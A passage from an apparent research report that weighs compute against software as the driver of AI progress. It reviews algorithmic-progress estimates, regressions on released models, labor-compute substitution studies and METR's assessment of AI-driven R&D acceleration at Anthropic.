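The compute-dependent methods went from harmful in the smaller model to roughly neutral in the larger one, so the experiment never reached the scale where they are supposed to help. The methods classed as compute-independent lost about half of their combined gain in the larger model. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these methods may not be fully independent of compute.

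Josephson suggests that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99 percent of the historical gain, which seems too high. Multiplying the paper's own estimates and counting in doublings, as in the breakdown of the 3,360-fold gain, gives a share of 86 to 89 percent. This is close to Gundlach and colleagues' 88 percent, though both figures depend heavily on the transformer.

Josephson also replies to Davidson's point that algorithms kept improving even as experiments at the largest scale became rarer, suggesting that developers may not need experiments that large. Runs on dozens or hundreds of H100s can still show which ideas are promising. They are small for a leading company but far beyond what most outsiders can afford. This middle position is plausible. If so, a chip shortage would hurt universities and small companies well before it stopped research at the largest ones.

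### Better data as software progress

Epoch AI roughly guesses that software progress is about tenfold a year. At that rate, the methods used for DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as those used for GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. But the two models' designs aren't very different, which is one reason to think much of the progress came from data.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) makes the same argument by comparing two more similar models. Qwen3 has nearly the same design and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this mostly to Qwen3's larger dataset, which includes a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and practice questions like those on the tests. Some of the gain may therefore be better preparation for tests. Millidge presents the data explanation as an impression from experience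 and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. They trained models using up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored them on ten fairly easy question sets. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

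These gains also overlap. Multiplying them gives about 44-fold, but when Patel and Han changed both together, efficiency rose about 15-fold over the six years, or about 1.57-fold a year. Even with better data included, progress at this scale was much slower than the threefold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated.

Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so junk in its training data hurts it more than it would a large one. Strict filtering also leaves a large model with too little text, so it has to train on the same text many times. The gain from better recipes may also be larger than 3.7-fold, because much of their value lies in keeping very large training runs from breaking down. Both points imply that recipes matter more relative to data as compute grows, but the experiment stopped at too little compute to show this.

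### Experiments on research compute

None of these experiments measures how much faster research would go with more chips. A direct test would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of staff and experiment compute, then compare their progress. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed results from such a test among the data they wanted from AI companies. They note that the test would be expensive, but that using AI agents in place of human teams could make it cheaper.

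The nearest substitute measures how much compute a better researcher saves. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts eight AI research problems, with up to 40 hours on a single H100 for each attempt. The models and experts chose the experiments, and the same AI coding agent ran them all. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human attempts, which is like taking about 17 hours to reach a result that took an expert 40.

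So good judgment can replace some experiment compute. But since December 2025, the compute the models save in matching a given result has doubled every three months, while their final scores on the full budget have doubled only every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn had 540 model submissions classified, and none contained a component that was new to the literature, nor did any of the experts' submissions. Because each attempt used one chip, the test also can't show whether the models would recognise ideas that work only at scale.

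In other tests, agents used different amounts of compute, but the amounts weren't randomly assigned. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared 312 runs within fixed pairings of coding agent and model, and found a correlation of 0.55 between the share of the compute budget used and the score. This doesn't show that the extra compute helped, since an agent that is doing well may keep going. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents' gains usually leveled off after about nine hours, and much of the later compute went to retries, debugging and near-repeats of earlier experiments.

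Cunningham and colleagues report a similar result from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. On problems this small, current agents seem to be software-bound, in the sense that they run out of good ideas before they run out of chips.

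### What scale dependence would mean for the three outcomes

Scale dependence would probably slow a takeoff limited to existing chips. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers whose training compute kept growing, but only about every 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ operations. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers, so without another discovery that large, progress at fixed compute would be slower still. Estimates of the returns to research would also be too high, because they include gains that came from larger training runs.

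Forethought points out that scale dependence could also support the opposite conclusion. Larger training runs might make new kinds of methods possible, in which case an intelligence explosion that began after another great increase in compute might find many improvements that are useless today. This is speculative, but it makes past progress a poorer guide to the future. Better data is another possible way around a shortage of chips. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many improvements to data by trial and error. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that limits on data will slow an explosion but not stop it.

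The measured slopes are one reason to expect developers with the most chips to lead in software too. Ten times as much compute cuts an LSTM's loss above the floor by 14 percent and a transformer's by 19 percent, so the switch to transformers made the same advantage in chips more valuable. Another reason is that secrets may protect a leader less against rivals with many chips. Forethought argues that scale-dependent methods become easier to notice as compute grows. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly on 2026 budgets that someone would soon find it. A rival with few chips might try the same idea and see no clear gain.

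Small developers would gain less than frontier developers from new methods, even published ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that over roughly a decade, methods may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold for models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, compared with 3,360-fold at the frontier. Ten years of hardware improvement at the pace of Moore's law would give a 32-fold gain. Better data may partly make up for the smaller gain from methods, since it helped small models a great deal in Patel and Han's experiment and some of the best datasets are public.

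All of this applies to developers that train models from scratch. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the larger model it learned from, with about 3 percent of the training compute. A small developer with access to a large model can therefore get much of the benefit of a large training run without paying for one.

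## Statistics on what separates released models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use the test scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much chips and software have mattered. Small training experiments can't show this for the far larger models that companies release. Mertens and colleagues find that more compute explains most of the best models' progress, while better methods explain why reaching a modest score now takes much less compute.

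### How the regression divides performance

Every model in the data has a score on MMLU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Mertens and colleagues correct the scores for guessing and convert each score y to log-odds, ln(y ÷ (1 − y)), because a percentage can't rise above 100 however much compute a developer uses. They estimate training compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Then they fit

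log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term is the same for all models released around the same time, so it captures methods that spread to everyone. The developer term, the "secret sauce" of the paper's title, is the same for all of one company's models. The remainder is specific to each model.

Each term can be converted into an amount of compute. With compute and developer held equal, models released from July 2024 onward score 0.69 higher in log-odds than those released before October 2023. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, so shared progress was worth

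10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79) ≈ 7.5

times as much compute. Between the midpoints of the two periods, that is about 3.5-fold a year. But the gain was uneven. Models from the months in between already score 0.70 higher, so the regression shows no shared progress at all between them and the latest models.

By the same conversion, Nvidia and Microsoft use compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek uses it 2.3 times as efficiently. Models from the same developer differ almost as much. After allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, so a company with good methods doesn't benefit equally from them in every model.

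Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32 percent of the variation in scores, developers for 14 percent and shared progress for about 7 percent. The remaining 47 percent is specific to individual models.

### Different results at and below the frontier

Mertens and colleagues then compare two pairs of models. One pair is the best model in the first period and the best in the last. The other is the first model to score at least 15 percent and the smallest later model to do so, counting only major developers. The table shows how much each term added to the score, in log-odds.

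| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, which alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which offset part of the benefit. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they round to 80 to 90 percent.

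Below the frontier, the compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold, with shared progress and developer advantages contributing about equally. When small developers are included, the required compute fell about 8,000-fold.

The same period can therefore look compute-bound for leads and software-bound for diffusion. A company needed far more compute to build the best model, but matching an older one with little compute depended on better methods. The common-cause table does not cover such a period, because it assigns the same bottleneck to leads and diffusion.

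"Compute-bound" slightly overstates the frontier result. The regression measures shares of past growth, which alone can't show that better software would have added little. Mertens and colleagues expect frontier progress to slow if compute growth slows, which is reasonable only if software progress doesn't speed up to compensate.

The contrast also depends partly on how the models were chosen. The smallest model to reach a given score must use compute unusually well, while the highest-scoring model is likely to have used a lot of compute. Some difference between the two columns would appear even if chips and software mattered equally everywhere.

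### Missing compute figures and borrowed skill

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the data use an estimate of 10^27.6 operations from the website LifeArchitect.AI. If that estimate is ten times too high, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to about 2.1, and most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency disappears.

The 5,000-fold increase also overstates how fast frontier compute grew. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, puts growth in the compute used for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, or roughly 13-fold over the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. The comparison starts below the frontier, because OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 four months before Llama 2.

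As a check, Mertens and colleagues repeat the analysis without the closed models whose compute they had to take from LifeArchitect.AI. The best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, which used about 80 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Compute is still the largest contributor, at 1.5 log-odds. However, the published contributions add up to 1.2 log-odds, while the actual rise, from 30.2 to 73.2 percent, is 1.8 log-odds, so the exact shares are doubtful.

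Compute also seems to matter less among large models. In the half of the major developers' models that used the most compute, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47 log-odds. At that rate, a 5,000-fold increase would explain 1.7 of the 2.5 log-odds gained at the frontier, and shared progress would be worth about 50 times as much compute rather than 7.5 times. This half has only 61 models, and errors in the compute estimates alone would make the effect look smaller. Still, compute's dominance at the frontier is less certain than "80 to 90 percent" suggests.

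The developer advantages are least certain for the companies that matter most for leads. The estimates put OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at about 9 to 13 times the efficiency of small developers, but the standard errors are nearly as large, so the data are also consistent with no advantage.

The largest advantages belong to Nvidia and Microsoft, and they may partly reflect help from larger models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by pruning a larger model and then distilling the original into the pruned version. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic data. Epoch AI points out that compute figures usually exclude what was used to train the larger model, so distillation and synthetic data look like gains in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues deliberately count these "teacher models" as part of the secret sauce. That makes sense for predicting which company can build a capable model with little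 compute, but a newcomer with the same compute and no teacher couldn't get the same result.

A more general problem is that developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that if developers with better methods also train on more data, a regression attributes some of the effect of their skill to scale and underestimates software progress. If good methods let developers manage with less data, the regression overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress is 45 percent a year, the estimate is 16.5 percent when skill and data have a correlation of 0.5, and 93 percent when the correlation is −0.5.

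The developer term removes part of this problem because it captures a company's average skill, but it can't account for a company's habit of saving its best methods for its biggest runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that organisations with a lot of compute, such as OpenAI and Google, also made many of the most notable innovations. Skill and compute are therefore probably correlated, and the regression may overstate the effect of compute at the frontier.

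### Estimates of yearly software progress

The period term is one of several estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. The others differ widely.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Prediction of text, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 | Length of software tasks |
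| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Scores on many benchmarks |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | All training, a best guess |
| MIRI, 2025 | 60-fold | Not given | Catching up to existing capabilities |

The estimates differ partly because they count different improvements. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, while Epoch AI's tenfold guess also includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Post-training can bring large gains. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were about ten times as compute-efficient on some science and mathematics tests. But developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to measure the trend reliably.

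Small differences in the assumed benefit of compute also change the answer a great deal. Whitfill and colleagues calculate

software growth = (growth in task length ÷ s) − growth in training compute

where all growth rates are logarithmic and s is the percentage increase in task length from 1 percent more training compute. Suppose task length doubles every seven months and training compute grows 3.9-fold a year. With their estimate of s, 0.454, software improves about 3.5-fold a year. With s at 0.35, it improves nearly eightfold. Their value comes from only two families of models.

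*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) has the same difficulty. It scores 179 models on 38 benchmarks with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures the benefit of compute within model families. Its estimate of software progress is fourfold a year using the Llama 2 family and 20-fold using Llama 3.1. The paper's sixfold estimate uses the average benefit of compute across three Llama families.

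Errors of this kind could make even the lowest estimate in the table too high. Whitfill notes that the benefit of extra training data in the 2024 study is about a ninth of the benefit measured in controlled experiments. If the experiments are right, the study's logarithmic rate of progress is about nine times too high, and correcting it lowers the estimate from threefold a year to about 13 percent a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two kinds of study could differ for many other reasons.

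The highest estimate measures something closer to diffusion. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, finds the models that reach each level of capability with the least compute and tracks how quickly that minimum falls. The estimate includes gains from distillation, which Ho, Denain and colleagues try to exclude. Commenters on the LessWrong version argue that 60-fold is too high because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and test questions may leak into the training data.

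The method is also very sensitive to individual models. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, in a year.

It is still plausible that progress is faster for developers catching up than at the frontier. In the secret sauce data, the 50-fold fall for a 15 percent score took at most a little over two years. That is at least sixfold a year, compared with about 3.5-fold for shared progress. One possible reason is distillation, which helps a developer match an old model but not surpass the best one.

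How fast compute requirements fall matters for controls on dangerous capabilities. A 100-fold drop in the compute needed for a given capability takes about four years at a threefold reduction per year, and just over one year at 60-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that falling requirements will eventually let developers train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors.

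In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing exactly how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about an intelligence explosion, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

### Models trained to reason

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because training compute doesn't include the compute these models use while answering. When they included these models, they found that frontier progress depended less on compute, although compute remained the largest factor.

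This omission matters a lot for who was in the lead. On Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and o1 scores 2.28, even though o1 came out first. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 2.65. That is about a year of progress over GPT-4.5 at the frontier's usual pace, yet GPT-5 used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI had put more effort into post-training a smaller model. So within months of the end of the secret sauce data, OpenAI advanced the frontier without a larger training run, which is hard to explain if the frontier was strictly compute-bound.

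A later regression by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, extends to March 2026 and includes newer open-weight families such as Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. They estimate the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute, then check whether later models stay within that limit. On four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the limit barely moved from one period to the next. On difficult mathematics it kept rising, mainly for models with a lot of pretraining compute.

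The apparent bottleneck therefore depends on the test. MMLU-Pro relies heavily on knowledge, which favors large models, so a study based on it is likely to find that compute matters most. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on the same mathematics benchmark and found that shared progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute, up from 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro. Compute still accounted for about three-quarters of frontier performance.

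How far capabilities have spread to small models also varies by test. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models with 13 billion parameters, which are fairly cheap to run, now score about 94 percent in mathematics but only 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. Such a model can still be expensive to train if the developer uses an enormous amount of data. The regression counts only pretraining compute, so if a developer uses ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the gain looks like better software.

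## Evidence from inside AI developers

Comparisons based on training compute leave out most of the compute used to develop a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data and basic research. Progress could therefore depend heavily on chips even if final training runs aren't growing any faster.

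### How developers divide their research compute

Epoch AI got the 10 percent figure by comparing reports of OpenAI's total compute bill with its own estimates of what each released model's final training run cost on rented chips. OpenAI owned few chips at the time, so the bill covers nearly all its compute. The other 90 percent would include any large model that OpenAI trained but never released, so the share spent on experiments may be somewhat lower.

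Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with much less compute, also use far more of it for experiments than for final training runs.

A rival that knew exactly which methods worked could catch up by skipping most of the experiments. In OpenAI's case, it could repeat the final runs for about a tenth of the original research cost. But MiniMax and Zhipu still need a lot of experiments, even though they can already learn from what leading developers release. Getting a known method to work seems to be expensive in itself. A lead that looks like better software may therefore come partly from having more chips for experiments.

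Developers also use research compute to run AI systems that help with the research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Because the share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. How much compute this took from experiments depends on where the share started. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If its research compute grew at the same pace, it grew about 1.7-fold in six months. In that case, the compute left for everything else grew by 56 percent if coding went from 0.1 to 10 percent of research compute, but fell by 13 percent if coding went from 0.5 to 50 percent.

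### Whether labor can replace compute

The way companies respond to changing prices may show whether researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, a period in which compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies can easily use one in place of the other, they should have responded by buying a lot more compute per employee. The first version of their model is

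log(K ÷ H) = σ × log(w ÷ r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage, r is the price of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Below 1, a shortage of compute limits how much extra labor can achieve. Whitfill and Wu's estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes.

Their second version replaces K with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models:

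E = x × K ÷ T

Here T is the compute used to train models, and x is how many times smaller an experiment can be and still give results that carry over. If runs a thousandth of the size are enough, x is 1,000. As its models grow, a company in this version needs more research compute to run the same number of useful experiments. The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

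A made-up company shows how the same records can support both results. Its wages stay the same throughout.

| | First year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 100 | None |
| Price of a unit of compute | $1 million | $100,000 | One-tenth |
| Research compute | 100 units | 4,000 units | 40-fold |
| Compute for one large experiment | 10 units | 400 units | 40-fold |
| Price of one large experiment | $10 million | $40 million | 4-fold |
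| Number of large experiments | 10 | 10 | None |

The price per unit of compute fell to a tenth and the company bought 40 times as many units, so by that measure the elasticity is log(40) ÷ log(10), or 1.6. The price per large experiment rose fourfold and the company bought the same number, so by that measure the elasticity is zero. Either way, spending on compute rose from $100 million to $400 million. The disagreement is about whether compute for research really became cheaper.

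The number of large experiments is constant in this example. It is also constant in Whitfill and Wu's data, because they had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

The assumption also weakens a test that might have decided between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu note that if the first version were right, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimated elasticity, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. However, if research compute is always a third of training compute, the same quantity appears on both sides of the equation. With training compute held constant, the regression only tests whether companies had fewer employees when wages were high relative to the price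 of compute. They didn't, but fast-growing companies might keep hiring whatever the price of chips, and the staff figures include people who don't do research.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research compute is about nine times its compute for final training runs, rather than a third of it, though the two figures may define training differently. If an error in this ratio were the same every year, the constant term would absorb it and neither elasticity would be affected. A change in the ratio over time could affect both.

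The first result also depends on how compute prices are calculated and which years are included. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the prices another way, the elasticity falls from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the elasticity has moved from above 1 to below it. An elasticity of 0.89 would still imply only a mild limit, since under Davidson's ceiling formula unlimited labor would speed up research about 300-fold. With data only from 2020 onward, the estimate is 1.49, but the standard error of 0.67 is too large to show whether the true value is above 1.

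The choice of version matters greatly for a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, an explosion on fixed chips requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. They think this is fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI's help. Better algorithms don't remove the limit in the second version either, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for final training runs equally. But AI might become better than people at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, which would raise x and let the same chips support more useful experiments.

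### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access to much more detailed data than Whitfill and Wu had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers both public and unreleased models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

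METR measured Anthropic's progress using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

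When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would mean that the 1.9 figure exaggerates Anthropic's acceleration. So the difference isn't yet good evidence that Anthropic is pulling ahead of its rivals.

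Later internal models are evidence of a lasting acceleration, because they don't fit the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Someone looking only at public models could argue for that view, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but says this is very uncertain. Other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. AI still can't contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" of this.

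That is strong evidence that progress can speed up without training runs growing faster. If AI progress is 1.9 times as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, something else has accelerated. Training compute may still matter a great deal, because it kept growing throughout and nobody has tried the same research program with a fixed stock of chips.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check why METR reached that conclusion. Chips might already be plentiful, or METR might expect Anthropic to buy as many as it needs.

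Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and other measures directly relevant to the roles of chips and software. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but the public cannot check much of the argument behind them.

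Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, the company thinks rivals with their own chips could make good use of what it knows, which supports the idea that software leads depend partly on secrecy. It may also have had commercial reasons, since *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

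METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. The index itself is a more serious concern, because Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of the index's benchmarks, and good scores on well-specified tasks may not mean equal progress on messier work.

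Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's public figures were too cautious. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). However, it thought the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its separate review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven research.

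### Comparison with a 2025 forecast

A year earlier, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, how likely a much larger, threefold acceleration was before 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025).

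The survey defined a threefold acceleration as two years in which effective compute grows by at least the factor it grew by in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it grew tenfold a year in those six years, it grew a millionfold in total. Matching that in two years would take 1,000-fold growth a year. A twofold acceleration, in the same sense, would take 100-fold growth a year.

Because the index rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, Anthropic's 1.9-fold speed-up is closer to the 100-fold case. But Anthropic's figure and the survey's definition use different comparison periods. If effective compute was already growing 1.5 times as fast in 2024 and 2025 as it had from 2018 to 2024, a further 1.9-fold speed-up would bring the total speed-up to about 2.9-fold, almost enough to meet the survey's definition if it lasted two years. If growth hadn't changed before October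 2025, the total would be 1.9-fold.

The survey also asked about AI progress in general, and would have had a panel of experts judge the economic value of different models. METR's assessment covers benchmark scores at one company over about a year, so it can't show whether the forecasters were wrong. But anyone who thought a large acceleration was very unlikely should probably now consider it more likely.

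The forecasters' views on causes fit the Anthropic data better. Both groups thought that growth in physical compute was unlikely to accelerate much, and that improvements after the main training run were the most likely to speed up. They also agreed more closely about what would happen if AI could beat human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. In that case, the median expert put the chance of a threefold acceleration at 20.5 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 18 percent. With so few participants, these medians could easily have been different.

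### Research compute behind the acceleration

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the speed of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

Suppose chips and software each used to supply half of the growth in effective compute. If total growth doubles while the contribution from chips stays the same, software has to improve three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labor and experiment compute matter equally for finding better software, and experiment compute has only followed its old trend, labor has to become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate for the present is tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold.

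Measures of code output don't show how much faster the researchers are. METR (2026) found that an eightfold increase in Anthropic's code output could reflect two very different situations. In the first, AI has made coding at least 23 times as fast, but other work is now the bottleneck, so researchers have little use for the extra code. In the second, AI has made coding only moderately faster, but more code is still very valuable, so researchers write a lot of it.

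One of METR's interviews supports the first explanation. A researcher described staff as "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of a post by Tadepalli. Other researchers said they could now try many more ideas at once. If so, easier coding has probably increased demand for compute to run experiments.

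The post itself, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much of the credit. It uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes each researcher K times as productive, each extra chip also becomes more useful, because there are more good ideas to test. If chip prices stay the same, a company that wants the most progress for its money should also increase research compute K-fold. Labor then accounts for 55 percent of the combined gain and compute for 45 percent. Splitting METR's 80 percent in the same proportions attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI labor and 36 percent to research compute, with the other 20 percent coming from elsewhere.

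The difference can be large. Suppose software progress is 2.5 times as fast as before. With no extra research compute, Tadepalli's formula requires researchers to be about 5.3 times as productive. If research compute also grows 2.5-fold relative to its old trend, researchers need to be only 2.5 times as productive. (Both figures leave out the extra effort needed as ideas get harder to find.)

METR's confident statement about training compute doesn't conflict with this, because experiments and AI researchers use separate compute. METR's 80 percent could also be right as a claim about causes. If Anthropic bought more chips for research because AI had made them more useful, then without AI it would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra chips. But to find out how fast progress would be with a fixed chip supply, we need to separate the effects of the faster researchers and the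 extra chips. On Tadepalli's figures, nearly half of the AI-driven gain would disappear without the extra chips.

Tadepalli's argument is weakest on the price of extra chips, which Anthropic has to buy, rent, or take from training and customers. If the cost of extra chips rises quickly, Anthropic will have added less research compute, and AI labor will account for more of the 80 percent. According to Barlark, AI labor would account for all of it only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of research compute. Tadepalli doubts that a leading developer would take more than a year to move compute to where it is most useful.

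Some evidence suggests that Anthropic could get more chips. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. It also rents capacity from SpaceX, which avoids the wait for new data centers. But Anthropic's compute was already growing quickly before October 2025, so fast growth alone doesn't explain an acceleration. Tadepalli's account holds only if research compute started growing faster.

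An outside audit of compute use might have helped here. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public measures of how developers allocate compute, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. The most useful figures for this question would be the compute used each year for final training, experiments and running AI researchers, starting before the acceleration began.

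Until then, METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck ahead applies to a company that can keep adding compute. It doesn't test Davidson's ceiling, which applies when compute is fixed. Renting may also work better for one developer than for all. If AI makes experiments more valuable at every leading company at once, they will compete for the same chips and drive up rents faster than new factories can add supply. That would favour the companies that already own the most chips or can pay the most for them.

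## Whether national leads have followed chip holdings

Since October 2022, US export controls have kept most advanced AI chips from Chinese developers, while American developers could buy as many as they could afford. This is the closest thing to an experiment on whether leads follow chips. If compute limits progress, the capability gap between the two countries should be large and change with the gap in chips. If software does, the capability gap should be small, or change for reasons mostly unrelated to chips.

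### Export controls and China's chip supply

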